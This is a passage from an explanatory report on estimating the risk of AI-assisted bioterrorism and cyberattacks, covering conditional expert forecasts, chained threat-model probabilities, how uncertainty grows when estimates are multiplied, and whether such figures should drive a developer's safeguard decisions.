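The institute also asked what respondents would believe if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and AI users did much better. These conditional forecasts link an intermediate outcome that researchers can measure to a harm that they can't:

| Share of AI users completing the core tasks | Median forecast of outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
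| 50% | 1.3% |

The three points lie almost on a straight line. Annual risk rises by about 0.022 percentage points for each additional percentage point of success, starting from about 0.19% at zero success. The medians therefore imply that well over half of the 0.3% risk would remain even if no novice with AI could do the work. This is plausible, because the definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and trained scientists could also carry out an attack. This remaining risk also helps explain why a poor result for novices lowered the estimate so little.

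A developer could use this line to estimate the risk from the next trial's result. But nobody has tested it, and a few years without an outbreak are too few to distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 0.7%. A line twice as steep, or a flat one, would fit the observations so far equally well.

Researchers can at least check whether people stand by their conditional forecasts when a condition comes true. The 2025 study allows a rough check. Its median expert had put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, and o3 had done so before the second survey began. Yet the median in that survey was again 0.3%. The respondents were not the same group, the definition of an outbreak differed slightly, and some respondents may not have known about o3. Still, the predicted fivefold increase largely failed to appear. It would be unwise to treat the rise from 0.3% to 1.3% as more than a record of how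 people expected their estimates to change.

A better check would be to ask the same people for conditional forecasts of AI-assisted break-ins and compare those forecasts with the actual count a year later.

### Multiplying along a threat model

Asking for the risk in one number hides the reasons for it. Quantitative risk models instead follow a threat model step by step and ask for the probability of each step, given that the attacker has completed the previous one:

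P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

Each step's probability has to be estimated given success at the earlier steps, because the attackers who can do one step may be the same ones who can do the next. If one attacker in ten can do the first step and those same people are the only ones who can do the second, 10% of attackers can complete both. Multiplying the two overall rates would wrongly give 1%.

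*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies this approach to attackers working alone or in very small groups. The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could make a virus, the share who could also organise an attack without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Without further AI progress, Righetti estimates a 0.15% annual probability of an epidemic, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI helped an additional 10% of people with science degrees make influenza virus, and also helped them plan, the estimate would rise to about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%.

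Trials could improve the estimates of laboratory success and, to some extent, of planning, but they can't measure the share of people who would try. Righetti assumes that this share doubles among people without doctorates, because an easier attack would tempt more of them. If it stayed the same, the central values would give an annual risk of about 0.7% instead of 1%, so a substantial part of the increase depends on this assumption about motives.

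Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%. These estimates resemble the results of the institute's 2025 survey, but the two aren't independent, because Righetti used the survey to help set the model's values and the superforecasters who reviewed the model had taken part in the survey.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models of cyberattacks ranging from phishing to state espionage. Each combines the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of completing every step, and the damage from a successful attack. These inputs depend on the hardest task an AI model can solve on one of two hacking benchmarks, so the risk models convert a test score into an expected annual loss. In seven of the nine, the AI of late 2025 increased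 the expected loss.

Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They used the Delphi method, giving their estimates separately, discussing them, and then revising them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five invented experts. Where the researchers could compare the two, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also produced some odd results, including a fall in risk when elite spies used AI. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's failure to reproduce the wide ranges in the original estimates.

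The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is sensible because they had never seen such a system in use. As a result, the models are least precise for the most capable systems, which are the ones developers most need to be warned about.

### How uncertainty grows along a chain

An invented chain of four steps shows what happens when analysts multiply uncertain numbers:

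| Step | Middle value | 90% range | Can a trial narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1 | 0.2 to 5 | No |
| The attackers get the materials without being stopped | 20% | 10% to 40% | Partly, with harmless test orders |
| They then produce the virus | 6% | 2% to 18% | Yes, using a harmless virus |
| The release then starts an epidemic | 20% | 10% to 40% | No |
| **Annual risk of an epidemic** | **0.24%** | **0.03% to 2.1%** | |

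Multiplying all the low values gives 0.004%, and multiplying all the high ones gives 14%. These extremes are too wide to be a 90% range, because all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction if the errors are independent. The ends of each range are a constant factor away from its middle value: 5 for the first step, then 2, 3 and 2. If the uncertainties follow a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical when measured in such factors, the factor for the product is e^x, where

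x = √((ln 5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 2.18

This makes the factor about 8.9. Dividing and multiplying 0.24% by 8.9 gives the range in the last row. Its upper end is about 80 times its lower end, compared with 25 times for the most uncertain single step.

Suppose a perfect trial showed that the chance of producing the virus was exactly 6%. The upper end of the range would still be about 43 times the lower end. Learning the exact number of attempts instead would leave a ratio of about 19. Laboratory trials are worth running, but in this example good intelligence about attackers would narrow the range more.

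The errors may not be independent, because an expert who is too pessimistic about one step may be too pessimistic about all of them. The true range is then closer to the extremes. Murray and colleagues allow for this by drawing all the values in each simulated run from the same expert. No calculation can allow for a step the analysts forgot or an attacker who takes a different route.

### False precision

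Critics object that a figure such as 0.24% looks like a measurement when it is a product of guesses. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes research on AI and biological risk as nascent and often speculative. Analysts have had the same dispute about terrorism for years. Righetti notes that two experts on nuclear terrorism reached very different conclusions with similar models. In a 2005 survey, experts put the chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years at 50%. A single outcome could not have shown whether 50% was a good estimate.

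The model implies 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $105 billion at $8.75 million per life. Righetti concludes that this would meet the $100 billion definition of severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. But the reviewers' medians imply about 6,000, or $52 billion. With ranges this wide, it makes little sense for a decision to depend on whether the middle estimate is above or below $100 billion.

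The usual reply is that a developer's decisions imply an estimate of the risk even if it refuses to give one. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million a year and would halve the chance of an epidemic that would cost $1 trillion. The safeguard is worth its cost if it lowers the annual probability by more than 0.05 percentage points, which it does if the annual risk without it is above 0.1%. A developer that claims to care about the harm to everyone but leaves the safeguard out is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%. If it states that estimate openly, other people can dispute it.

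The reply doesn't make the estimate more accurate. It shows what a developer would have to believe to justify a decision, but the developer may have made that decision because of competition or a legal duty. Still, a wide range can be enough to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. The risk would have to exceed only 0.01% to justify a $50 million safeguard, which is below the whole range in the four-step chain, but it would have to exceed 10% to justify a $50 billion one, which is far above the range.

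At $500 million, the threshold of 0.1% lies inside the range, and the chain gives about a one in four chance that the true risk is below it. The average risk matters more than the middle value, because a small chance of a high risk adds a lot of expected harm. The average in this example is almost 0.6%, more than twice the middle value, so the safeguard is worth buying. But that average depends heavily on the upper end of the range, where the evidence is weakest.

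The critics are therefore right to reject a single figure near a threshold, but that doesn't justify avoiding numbers altogether. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and publish them mainly so that experts can see where they disagree. A developer could do the same by publishing the range for each step, the source of each estimate, and the level of risk at which its decision would change. If the decision depended on how many people would attempt an attack, outsiders could see that another laboratory trial would not settle it.
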